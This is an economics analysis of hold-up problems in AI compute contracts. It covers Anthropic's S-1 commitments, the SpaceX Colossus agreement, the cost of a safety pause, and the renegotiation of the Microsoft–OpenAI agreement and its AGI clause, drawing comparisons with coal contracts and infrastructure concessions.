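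An experiment casts some doubt on how strictly people follow this logic. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz had 490 participants make cooperative investments and then allowed them to renegotiate. Participants with option contracts had significantly stronger incentives to invest than those with no contract, although standard theory predicts that a contract would not help. One explanation is that people treat the original terms as a standard of fairness and resent departures from them. Companies with lawyers and billions of dollars at stake may be less swayed by fairness, but the result suggests that written terms can matter even when the parties are free to drop them.

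Much safety work is partly a cooperative investment. When a lab tests a model thoroughly before a cloud provider sells access to it, the provider faces fewer complaints and lawsuits, but a fixed price gives the lab no share of that benefit.

In *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) studied an even simpler contract, which fixes the quantity and the price. Suppose a lab will need either 140 or 60 units of compute, with equal probability. The provider can spend 80 on equipment that lowers its costs by 1 per unit supplied. The parties sign a contract for 100 units, adjust the quantity once they know the lab's needs, and split any gain from the adjustment equally.

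| | Lab needs 140 | Lab needs 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost saving | 140 | 60 | 100 |
| Provider's benefit with no contract | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Provider's benefit with a contract for 100 | 120 | 80 | 100 |

When the lab needs 140 units, the provider keeps the full saving on the 100 units in the contract but only half of the saving on the other 40. Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing 20 a "holdup tax". When the lab needs only 60, the provider could insist on supplying all 100, so the lab must pay to be released from the other 40. Lower costs improve the provider's fallback by 100 but reduce the gain from cancelling those 40 units by 40, and the provider bears half of that reduction. The provider therefore gains 80, which is 20 more than the real saving of 60. This "breach subsidy" offsets the tax, so the provider expects a benefit of 100 and invests. Without a contract,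 it would expect 50 and would not invest.

The same quantity works even if the parties split the gains in some other fixed proportion, which helps when neither can predict who will have more bargaining power. But this requires a court that will order the parties to carry out the contract (specific performance). Courts more often award expectation damages, enough money to leave the injured party as well off as if the other had performed. The lab could then cancel 40 units and compensate the provider for its lost profit, including the full saving on those units. A contract for 100 units would therefore give the provider an incentive to invest too much, and the right quantity in this example falls to about 87. Expectation damages also require the court to estimate the provider's costs, and they generally fail when both parties need to invest.

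Take-or-pay contracts for compute resemble these fixed-quantity terms. A lab could also promise a fixed quantity of safety work, such as 500 hours of red-teaming. That would protect an outside testing firm that had hired staff for the job. However, a court can count hours more easily than it can judge how thoroughly the testers worked.

### When the people a clause protects are absent

Options and fixed quantities protect an investor against its partner, but most of the people a safety term protects are not party to the contract, and neither design gives them a fallback.

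Suppose a compute agreement contains a clause that delays the release of a model until the lab has completed certain tests. The delay costs the lab 30 and the provider 15. It also prevents expected harm of 100, of which the lab would bear 10 through lawsuits and lost customers. Deleting the clause has these effects:

| | Lab | Provider | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing sooner | 30 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
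| Expected harm | −10 | 0 | −90 | −100 |
| Net effect | 20 | 15 | −90 | −55 |

The two parties together gain 35 from deleting the clause, so they voluntarily agree to delete it, even though society loses 55. Neither party has threatened or deceived the other, and by the four-part test this is not hold-up. A lab with plenty of money and several providers to choose from would do the same.

The people who stand to lose 90 are unlikely to bargain to keep the clause, because they number in the millions, most have never heard of it, and each would prefer that somebody else paid. Economists often defend private bargaining with the Coase theorem, which says that everyone affected will reach an efficient result if they can bargain freely with full information. Under those conditions, these people could offer the lab and provider 40 to keep the clause, and everyone would be better off.

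The clause survives if the two parties together bear more than 45 of the expected harm. Suppose a liability law makes the lab bear 40. The lab would now lose 10 by deleting the clause and would refuse if it decided alone. But the provider still gains 15, so it could offer a discount of 12, which leaves both slightly ahead. A provider with leverage could threaten the lab instead. Liability of 50 would protect the clause against the discount, because the lab would lose more than the provider is willing to pay, but a serious enough threat could still succeed.

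An outsider with a veto over the change would help only if the lab and provider couldn't buy its consent, for which they would pay up to 35. A body that gains nothing from keeping the clause might accept 5, while one that represented the people who stand to lose 90 would refuse even 35.

Keeping every safety clause forever would also be a mistake. Suppose better evidence shows that the clause prevents harm of only 40, of which the lab bears 4. Deleting it would now benefit society by 5. The parties would delete it with or without this evidence, so their agreement is no evidence that the clause has become unnecessary. Someone who considers the wider harm has to make that judgment.

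### Coal contracts

Compute contracts are too new and too secret for anyone to have studied hundreds of them. Coal contracts are the best-documented comparison. A power station built beside a mine can't easily buy coal elsewhere, and the mine may have no other customer nearby.

In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) examined 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. He compared their length with signs that the parties depended on each other, such as a power station located at the mouth of the mine. Where relationship-specific investments mattered more, the parties made longer commitments and relied less on repeated bargaining.

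Companies choose their investments and contracts together, so this pattern does not prove that specific investments cause long contracts. A long contract may also encourage a utility to build a less flexible plant. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by studying the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, a change the companies had not chosen. Kacker compared contracts before and after the amendments, and between utilities that the law affected differently, and found that weaker ties led to shorter contracts at fixed prices. Contracts also became shorter in the wider market. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* puts the average length of a coal contract at about 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s.

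Joskow (1989), in *The performance of long term contracts*, studied coal contracts after market prices fell unexpectedly in the 1980s. Contract prices were slow to follow, so many utilities went on paying more than new supplies would have cost, although some pressed for better terms. The contracts did much of what they were meant to do, since suppliers that had opened mines for one customer kept most of their protection when that customer had good reason to leave.

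The evidence carries over fairly well to the price and quantity of compute. A provider that builds for a single lab has the same reason to want a long commitment as a mine owner. But chips become outdated within years, while a coal seam keeps its value for decades, so the two sides are likely to want to revise a compute contract sooner. American utilities could also tolerate a high coal price more easily than a lab that is losing money could tolerate a high compute price, because regulations at the time let utilities pass much of their fuel cost on to customers.

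Coal contracts are a much weaker guide to safety terms. A coal supplier lost money if the price fell, so it had a reason to defend the contract, and it also had the right to do so. A testing clause usually has no such beneficiary among the negotiating parties.

### Infrastructure concessions in Latin America

In a concession, a government gives a company the right to run a service, such as a water system or toll road, for a fixed period in return for promises about investment and prices. Most of the people who depend on those promises are households and drivers who don't sign the contract. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004), World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch studied more than 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean governments awarded between the mid-1980s and 2000.

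The parties renegotiated about 30 per cent of these contracts. The share was 55 per cent in transport and 74 per cent in water and sanitation. The first renegotiation came on average 2.2 years after the award, although many concessions were meant to last for decades. The operating company asked for the change in 61 per cent of cases, the government in 26 per cent, and both together in 13 per cent.

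| Change | Share of renegotiated contracts |
|---|---|
| Later deadlines for investment | 69% |
| Earlier deadlines for investment | 18% |
| Higher prices for users | 62% |
| Lower prices for users | 19% |
| Smaller investment obligations | 62% |
| Longer concession | 38% |

Most of these changes favoured the operator, and users often faced higher bills or a longer wait for new pipes and roads as a result. Some were probably justified, because several countries had severe currency crises, which could ruin, through no fault of its own, a company that earned pesos and owed dollars. But the speed of the first renegotiation suggests that companies could also win an auction with an unrealistically low bid, knowing that the government would find it embarrassing and disruptive to replace them. In Guasch's data, governments and operators renegotiated 46 per cent of the concessions awarded by competitive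 bidding but only 8 per cent of those awarded through direct negotiation.

The parties renegotiated 17 per cent of concessions where a regulatory body existed, compared with 61 per cent where none did. Countries that set up regulators may have been better governed in other ways, so the regulators may not account for the whole difference. Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub later analysed 307 water and transport concessions in five countries, controlling for other characteristics of the contracts and the economy, and still found fewer renegotiations where a regulator existed.

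The nearest parallel in AI is a lab that wins a government contract with generous safety promises and asks to loosen them once a ministry depends on its model. The ministry may accept weaker testing to avoid an interruption it would have to explain, and the public, like the water users, has no part in the talks. The parallel is weaker where several labs offer similar models, because a ministry can replace a model more easily than a city can replace its water company. It doesn't apply to safety frameworks, which a lab can change without asking anyone. Guasch's percentages show how early renegotiation can start and how often people with no part in it end up worse off. They are not a forecast for AI, because they come from a period of unusual economic turmoil and from contracts that governments were still learning to write.

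## Who depends on whom in compute contracts

A compute contract can expose both sides to hold-up. The lab adapts its work to machines that someone else owns, while the provider builds so much capacity that few other customers could use it all.

### What each side would lose

The lab's clearest specific investment is software. Different families of AI chips need different low-level code, and engineers can spend months tuning a model to run at full speed on one family. Many companies rent out Nvidia's chips, so code written for them keeps most of its value when a lab changes provider. Code written for Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) ties a lab more closely to the company that designed the chips.

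Even so, a lab that depends on one family of chips doesn't have to rent them all from one company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A separate company would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, which could then run its TPU software on machines Google did not own.

Reserved capacity creates a different kind of dependence, because a lab counting on a delivery date may have turned down other offers. If the provider then reopens the terms, the lab may need months to find as many chips elsewhere.

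Investment from a supplier can also make a lab more dependent on that supplier. A cloud provider may pay for its shares in a lab partly in cloud credit, which the lab can spend only on that provider's machines. If the lab leaves, it loses most or all of the value of its unspent credit.

Cash has a similar effect when the recipient also promises to buy from the investor. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Microsoft's November 2025 commitment to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside Anthropic's commitment to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met. The unpaid money gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with Amazon. These investors have little formal say, since Anthropic's "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares, according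 to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The provider's specific investment is in buildings, cooling and power connections. Other tenants could use most of this equipment, but few need hundreds of megawatts in one place. In the Apollo and Blackstone deal, Broadcom reportedly agreed to support the resale value of the chips behind the safer portions of the debt. Lenders ask for this kind of support when they doubt that the next user would pay enough. They worry partly because chips age fast, and probably also because the equipment would be worth less without Anthropic.

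### What Anthropic has promised to pay

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that companies file in the United States before selling shares to the public. It amended the filing on 2 and 10 November. Press reports have put its spending commitments between $475 billion and $900 billion. The figures differ mainly because the reports count different things, and partly because Anthropic kept signing and enlarging contracts through October.

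*Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed Reuters' figures from a September draft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, itemised an October draft. Two Fortune articles used the public S-1: Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) give the totals from the amendments.

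| Document | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| September draft | $518 billion or more | Infrastructure over the next ten years |
| October draft | Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts, TPUs from Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| S-1, 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases only |
| S-1, 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of compute deals, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
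| Amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind, including conditional ones |
| Amendment, 10 November | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute |

The last figure is the most recent, but it overstates what Anthropic is certain to owe. Of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment, $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or belongs to contracts that someone has a right to end. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

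*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the split between the largest cloud providers. The table adds SpaceX, whose figure is the maximum spending (International Business Times UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026), while the other three figures are minimums.

| Provider | Amount | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
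| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

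Anthropic owes the first three amounts, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google also expects to supply the extra capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. That is less than a sixth of what it must pay suppliers in the year from September, so Anthropic carries most of the risk that demand will fall.

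### The SpaceX agreement

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI lab xAI in February 2026 and now owns Colossus, the data centres in Memphis that xAI built to train its Grok models. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of the first site, Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

SpaceX published the main terms of its computing deal with Anthropic in its S-1 on 20 May. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (S-1, quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the deal at its full three-year value.

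A week later, in posts quoted in The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk described a much shorter deal, a 180-day lease with a 90-day right of cancellation. He wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said that SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight.

The two descriptions are largely consistent. According to SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June, quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), either side could give notice only after the first three months. With the 90-day notice period, each side was bound for at least about 180 days. If neither gave notice, payments would continue until May 2029. Anthropic had therefore firmly committed to at most $7.5 billion of the $45 billion.

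Musk also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Claude, Anthropic's model, harms humanity. Only his own statements support this. The termination terms described in the two companies' filings include no such condition, but SpaceX did not file the agreements themselves, so the public can't rule one out. His statements deserve some weight because he controls SpaceX's shareholder votes, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Once SpaceX can give notice, it can end the agreements for any reason, so a harm clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act before then or switch off the machines in less than 90 days.

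The companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic's S-1 describes several agreements, signed and amended between May and October, under which Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. Neither side can give notice to terminate until the initial periods end, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May.

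If Anthropic left both agreements at the first opportunity, it would pay about $12 billion to $19 billion from December, depending on how the monthly fee is split between them. This is a small part of the $120.5 billion ceiling.

It is unclear whether the deal will last longer. In November the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), relayed a report that Anthropic executives had told analysts the contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that he would happily take all the compute back. Days later he said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Both accounts are second-hand, and each company benefits from appearing not to need the other. The October terms remain the strongest evidence of the deal's status.

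### Has either side held up the other?

The four-part test gives somewhat different answers for the two companies.

| Condition | Anthropic as the exposed party | SpaceX as the exposed party |
|---|---|---|
| Specific investment | Small: its software for Nvidia chips works elsewhere | Uncertain: other tenants want the capacity while chips are scarce |
| Gap in the contract | Yes: no price or supply is guaranteed beyond the notice period | Yes: no revenue is guaranteed beyond the notice period |
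| New demand | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Costly exit | Yes, in the first half of 2027 | Yes, if the chip shortage eases |

Anthropic's exposure comes mainly from timing. It raised usage limits for some customers when it first rented Colossus 1, and it would have to disappoint customers if it lost that capacity. SpaceX can leave in spring 2027, while nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September of that year. Anthropic will have other capacity by then, but perhaps not enough to replace machines that cost $3.1 billion a month.

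In June, SpaceX wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity it rents out "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or that it could use the machines for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on the contract, because a company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. Bloomberg later reported that SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). If so, the site may be worth less for training Grok than SpaceX suggested, though a tenant that needs only one site might not mind.

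The revenue figures suggest much greater dependence. Anthropic supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. But SpaceX's quasi-rent depends on how much less another tenant would pay, not on Anthropic's share of its revenue. SpaceX would lose little from Anthropic's departure if another lab would pay the same fee the next month. If the best new tenant would pay only $2 billion a month instead of $3.1 billion, Anthropic could use the $1.1 billion difference to bargain for a lower price.

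The monthly fee rose from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion as part of an expansion of the deal, so the increase doesn't show that SpaceX raised its price for the same machines. It therefore doesn't establish the new demand that the test requires. The two companies also moved the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. A party that wanted to exploit the other's dependence would be unlikely to agree to wait another five months before it could give notice.

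The short notice period does not itself show bad faith. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that SpaceX gave the AI company Reflection the same right to leave on 90 days' notice after three months. Musk also said publicly, within weeks of the first agreement, that he might want the compute back, so Anthropic could hardly claim surprise if he took it.

On this evidence, the two companies depend on each other, but neither has held up the other. That could change early in 2027. If SpaceX then threatened to give notice unless Anthropic paid more or altered how Claude behaves on some subject that matters to Musk, Anthropic would face a new demand when leaving was expensive. A demand about Claude's behaviour might improve safety or damage it, and Anthropic would have trouble telling which SpaceX intended, because SpaceX also sells a competing model.

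Anthropic's investment in software for Google's and Amazon's chips is more specific, but long contracts protect it against sudden withdrawal, and the minimum payments protect the providers. Gaps remain over matters such as delivery dates and who gets priority in a shortage. In its S-1, Anthropic warns that these suppliers, which compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warns that suppliers who rely on outside lenders might delay, reprice or reduce promised capacity if financing becomes unavailable. A supplier that can't borrow isn't holding Anthropic up, but Anthropic might find it hard to distinguish from one that is bluffing.

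### What a safety pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic stopped work on a new model for three months because the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so either it would have chosen to pause at the time or a government would have ordered it to.

Three months of the SpaceX fee comes to $3.75 billion at the original rate and $9.3 billion at the rate Anthropic expects to pay from December. Anthropic would waste the whole amount only if every machine stood idle, which is unlikely because it could keep serving customers with older models.

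The table assumes that half the machines already serve customers and cover their own cost, while the other half were training the model Anthropic has paused. In the last row, Anthropic switches the training machines to serving customers, but earns only 60 cents for each dollar of fees because it has to cut prices to find enough buyers.

| Fees not covered over three months | At $1.25 billion a month | At $3.1 billion a month |
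|---|---|---|
| All machines idle | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Training machines idle | $1.88 billion | $4.65 billion |
| Training machines switched to customers | $0.75 billion | $1.86 billion |

These proportions are only illustrative. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that Anthropic spent much more of its compute budget developing models than serving customers, so a halt to all training could free more machines than customers would use. A pause on one model would free far fewer, because researchers could use the machines to work on other models or the missing safeguards.

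Anthropic owes the fee whether or not it pauses, so the fee is not a cost of pausing. Under an hourly contract, Anthropic could cut its bill by switching the machines off, but take-or-pay terms remove that saving. The pause costs Anthropic what it would have earned from the new model in those months, minus what it can earn by using the machines for something else.

The right to end a SpaceX contract limits how much money a pause would waste. Once the initial periods end, a lab that expected a long pause could give notice and owe at most another 90 days of fees, though it would lose the machines, perhaps to a rival. The contracts with Google and Amazon offer no such exit, and the waste under them depends largely on how they measure the minimum. If Anthropic has until the end of the contract to reach it, it can use less compute this spring and more next year. If it must reach a minimum every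 quarter, it pays for the unused compute right away.

Anthropic could afford to pay for three months of idle compute, even across all its contracts. That would cost about $17.7 billion, a quarter of the $70.7 billion due in the coming year, and the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Lost sales might hurt more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so if a late model drove away a fifth of its business for a year, it would lose about $13.6 billion in revenue, and some of those customers might never return.

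A lab that wants to be able to pause can buy more of its compute on short contracts, but these cost more. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and said it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Short contracts also tend to let the supplier leave. A contract that only the lab could end early would suit a pause better, though a provider would presumably charge even more for it.

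### Several suppliers and one large bill

Some of Anthropic's protection comes from having several suppliers. It has spent years building software that spreads its work across Trainium chips, TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. Unlike the software in the earlier example, which a lab adapted to one provider, Anthropic's would keep more of its value with other suppliers, and this should help it in bargaining. If one supplier asked it to release a model early, it could refuse and move some of its work to another. OpenAI had less room to do this when it relied mainly on Microsoft.

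Software that can run anywhere protects a buyer least when compute is scarce, because other suppliers may have no spare machines. A supplier as large as SpaceX would be hard to replace at short notice even if compute were less scarce. In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies that depend entirely on AI data centres. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX has other businesses, but if he is right, several of the smaller suppliers Anthropic is counting on may fail to deliver.

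Having many suppliers also doesn't reduce the total bill. Anthropic writes in its S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. The $451.6 billion it expects to owe by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to only $68 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to keep releasing better models, whoever owns the data centres and even if no supplier asks it to.

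This pressure fails the four-part test because nobody has made a new demand. It resembles the pressure on a company with heavy debts. As long as Anthropic has plenty of cash, the obligations should have little effect on whether a particular release is worth delaying, since the company must pay them either way. They matter much more if a delay might leave it unable to pay, or if it needs to raise money from investors who expect rapid growth.

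Anthropic has tried to avoid that point. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. Its cash and short-term investments would cover almost two years of payments at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue. The conditional contracts give it some additional flexibility. But the bills rise after 2027, and the safety margin depends on a forecast that Amodei describes as difficult.

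Competition may keep an AI company from pausing development even if its compute bills do not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, cheaper or more flexible compute would not by itself make Anthropic likely to pause alone.

On present evidence, the size of the compute bill threatens a future pause more than any single supplier's leverage does. The filings detail the obligations, but there is no public record of a supplier pressing Anthropic to weaken its safeguards. Suppliers could have applied such pressure privately, and a severe chip shortage would give all of them more leverage.

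Reducing dependence on suppliers can increase a company's exposure to fixed costs. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is leasing chips in data centres dedicated to its own use, so that it depends less on suppliers that compete with it. The five-year leases will cost $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic has reduced the financial risk by securing buildings and power early while delaying some chip orders until it knows more about demand. It will have more control over the chips it has already leased, but also a larger fixed bill to pay even if it leaves them idle.

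## How Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI have more than once renegotiated in public when one badly needed the other, which Anthropic and its suppliers have not yet done. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced three sets of changes to their agreement, which included removing a term that OpenAI had presented as a safeguard for its mission.

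The term concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it.

### The AGI clause and Microsoft's veto

Before 2019, OpenAI could easily change cloud providers. GeekWire, a technology news site, traced its moves using more than 200 court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI left Amazon for Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2016 after a disagreement over terms, then went to Google for a 2017 project that Microsoft thought too expensive. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Because OpenAI could rent equivalent chips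 elsewhere, neither company had much leverage over the other.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence to its technology. It invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said at the time of the first investment that it needed money for compute but that building a product would change its focus, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

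The AGI clause let OpenAI use its early systems to raise money from an investor while keeping its most powerful ones with a non-profit board whose stated duty was to humanity. According to OpenAI's website, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, the board had the final decision, and AGI was excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms.

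Microsoft obtained its own protection, an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including any change to OpenAI's structure. Investors had to approve these decisions by a majority weighted by how much each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

Each company therefore held a right that could hurt the other. OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's licence, and Microsoft could stop OpenAI from restructuring. The contract specified who held each right, but not what the holder could ask for in exchange for giving it up.

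It also left the meaning of AGI vague. The 36-page contract became public at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, and its definition is almost word for word the one in the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Experts could disagree in good faith for years about whether a system outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

In 2023 the companies added a financial test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI would also need systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft would thus lose its rights at about the time OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed. The test suited Microsoft as an investor, but it made the clause a worse indicator of danger, because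 a system could do great harm long before it could generate $100 billion in profit.

### The board fires Sam Altman

By late 2023 both companies had sunk a great deal into the partnership. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and diverted scarce chips from its own AI teams. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the investment was a "one-way door" and that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported from the trial. OpenAI relied on Microsoft as its only compute provider and main source of money.

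Microsoft could influence OpenAI's priorities without changing the contract. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that meeting a $100 million revenue target for 2022 was important for securing Microsoft's next investment. The target pushed a research lab towards selling products, but it was not hold-up, because Microsoft had no duty to invest more.

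OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary to employ him. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares that staff stood to lose. OpenAI employees then signed a letter threatening to move to the subsidiary unless the board resigned.

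Nadella testified that he "wanted to hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News, and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. Microsoft had a good but expensive alternative to the partnership, because it could hire the staff and already had a licence to the technology. In a 2023 interview quoted by The American Bazaar, Nadella had claimed "all the IP rights and all the capability". The board's alternative was to run a company with almost no employees.

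On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Microsoft executives had commented on board candidates that day. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored those views. Nadella (2023) publicly called the new board a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance" in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*.

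This episode doesn't meet the four-part test for hold-up. The board started the crisis, and there is no sign that Microsoft asked for new contract terms. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff reduced the practical value of the AGI clause. OpenAI had already licensed its technology to Microsoft, so employees who left could keep using much of it there. A later board that wanted to declare AGI against the wishes of Altman and his staff would have had to expect them to threaten to leave again.

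### More cloud providers

OpenAI soon wanted more compute than Microsoft was supplying. On 21 January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others. The project would have conflicted with Microsoft's exclusive right to provide new capacity, but the same day Microsoft (2025) announced that it had exchanged this right for a right of first refusal, which let it match a rival's offer before OpenAI could accept. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

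Microsoft had built data centres for OpenAI and risked losing future orders. In return for its consent, it got a large new purchase commitment. It also kept, through 2030, its licence, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models). OpenAI gained a credible alternative to Microsoft for the first time since 2019, though a weak one, because a rival might hesitate to spend months preparing an offer that Microsoft could match.

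Neither company seems to have forced the other to change the agreement. OpenAI wanted more chips, and Microsoft avoided paying for all of them while keeping the rights it valued most.

### What Microsoft's consent cost

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon its "capped-profit" structure, which limited what investors could earn. The cap was generous; Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, remarked in 2019 that it was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. But new investors wanted ordinary shares, and a financing round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion if it missed the deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

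OpenAI could not meet the deadline without Microsoft's approval. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that the 2019 veto covered this conversion. On 11 September 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI, and the two companies gave themselves 45 days to agree on final terms.

OpenAI had leverage too. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw the board's sole power to declare AGI as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. The board would have had a financial motive for one, because OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once it declared AGI. That share was roughly 20 per cent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, or $4 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion, about OpenAI's level in 2025.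 Microsoft would probably have gone to court, and the definition of AGI was so vague that neither side could be confident of winning.

They also had to agree on Microsoft's share of the new company. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation would presumably have entitled Microsoft to a larger percentage, because the old caps limited its claim to a sum of money. The companies settled on 32.5 per cent, which new investment diluted to about 27 per cent, worth $135 billion. In early 2023 Microsoft had hoped for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

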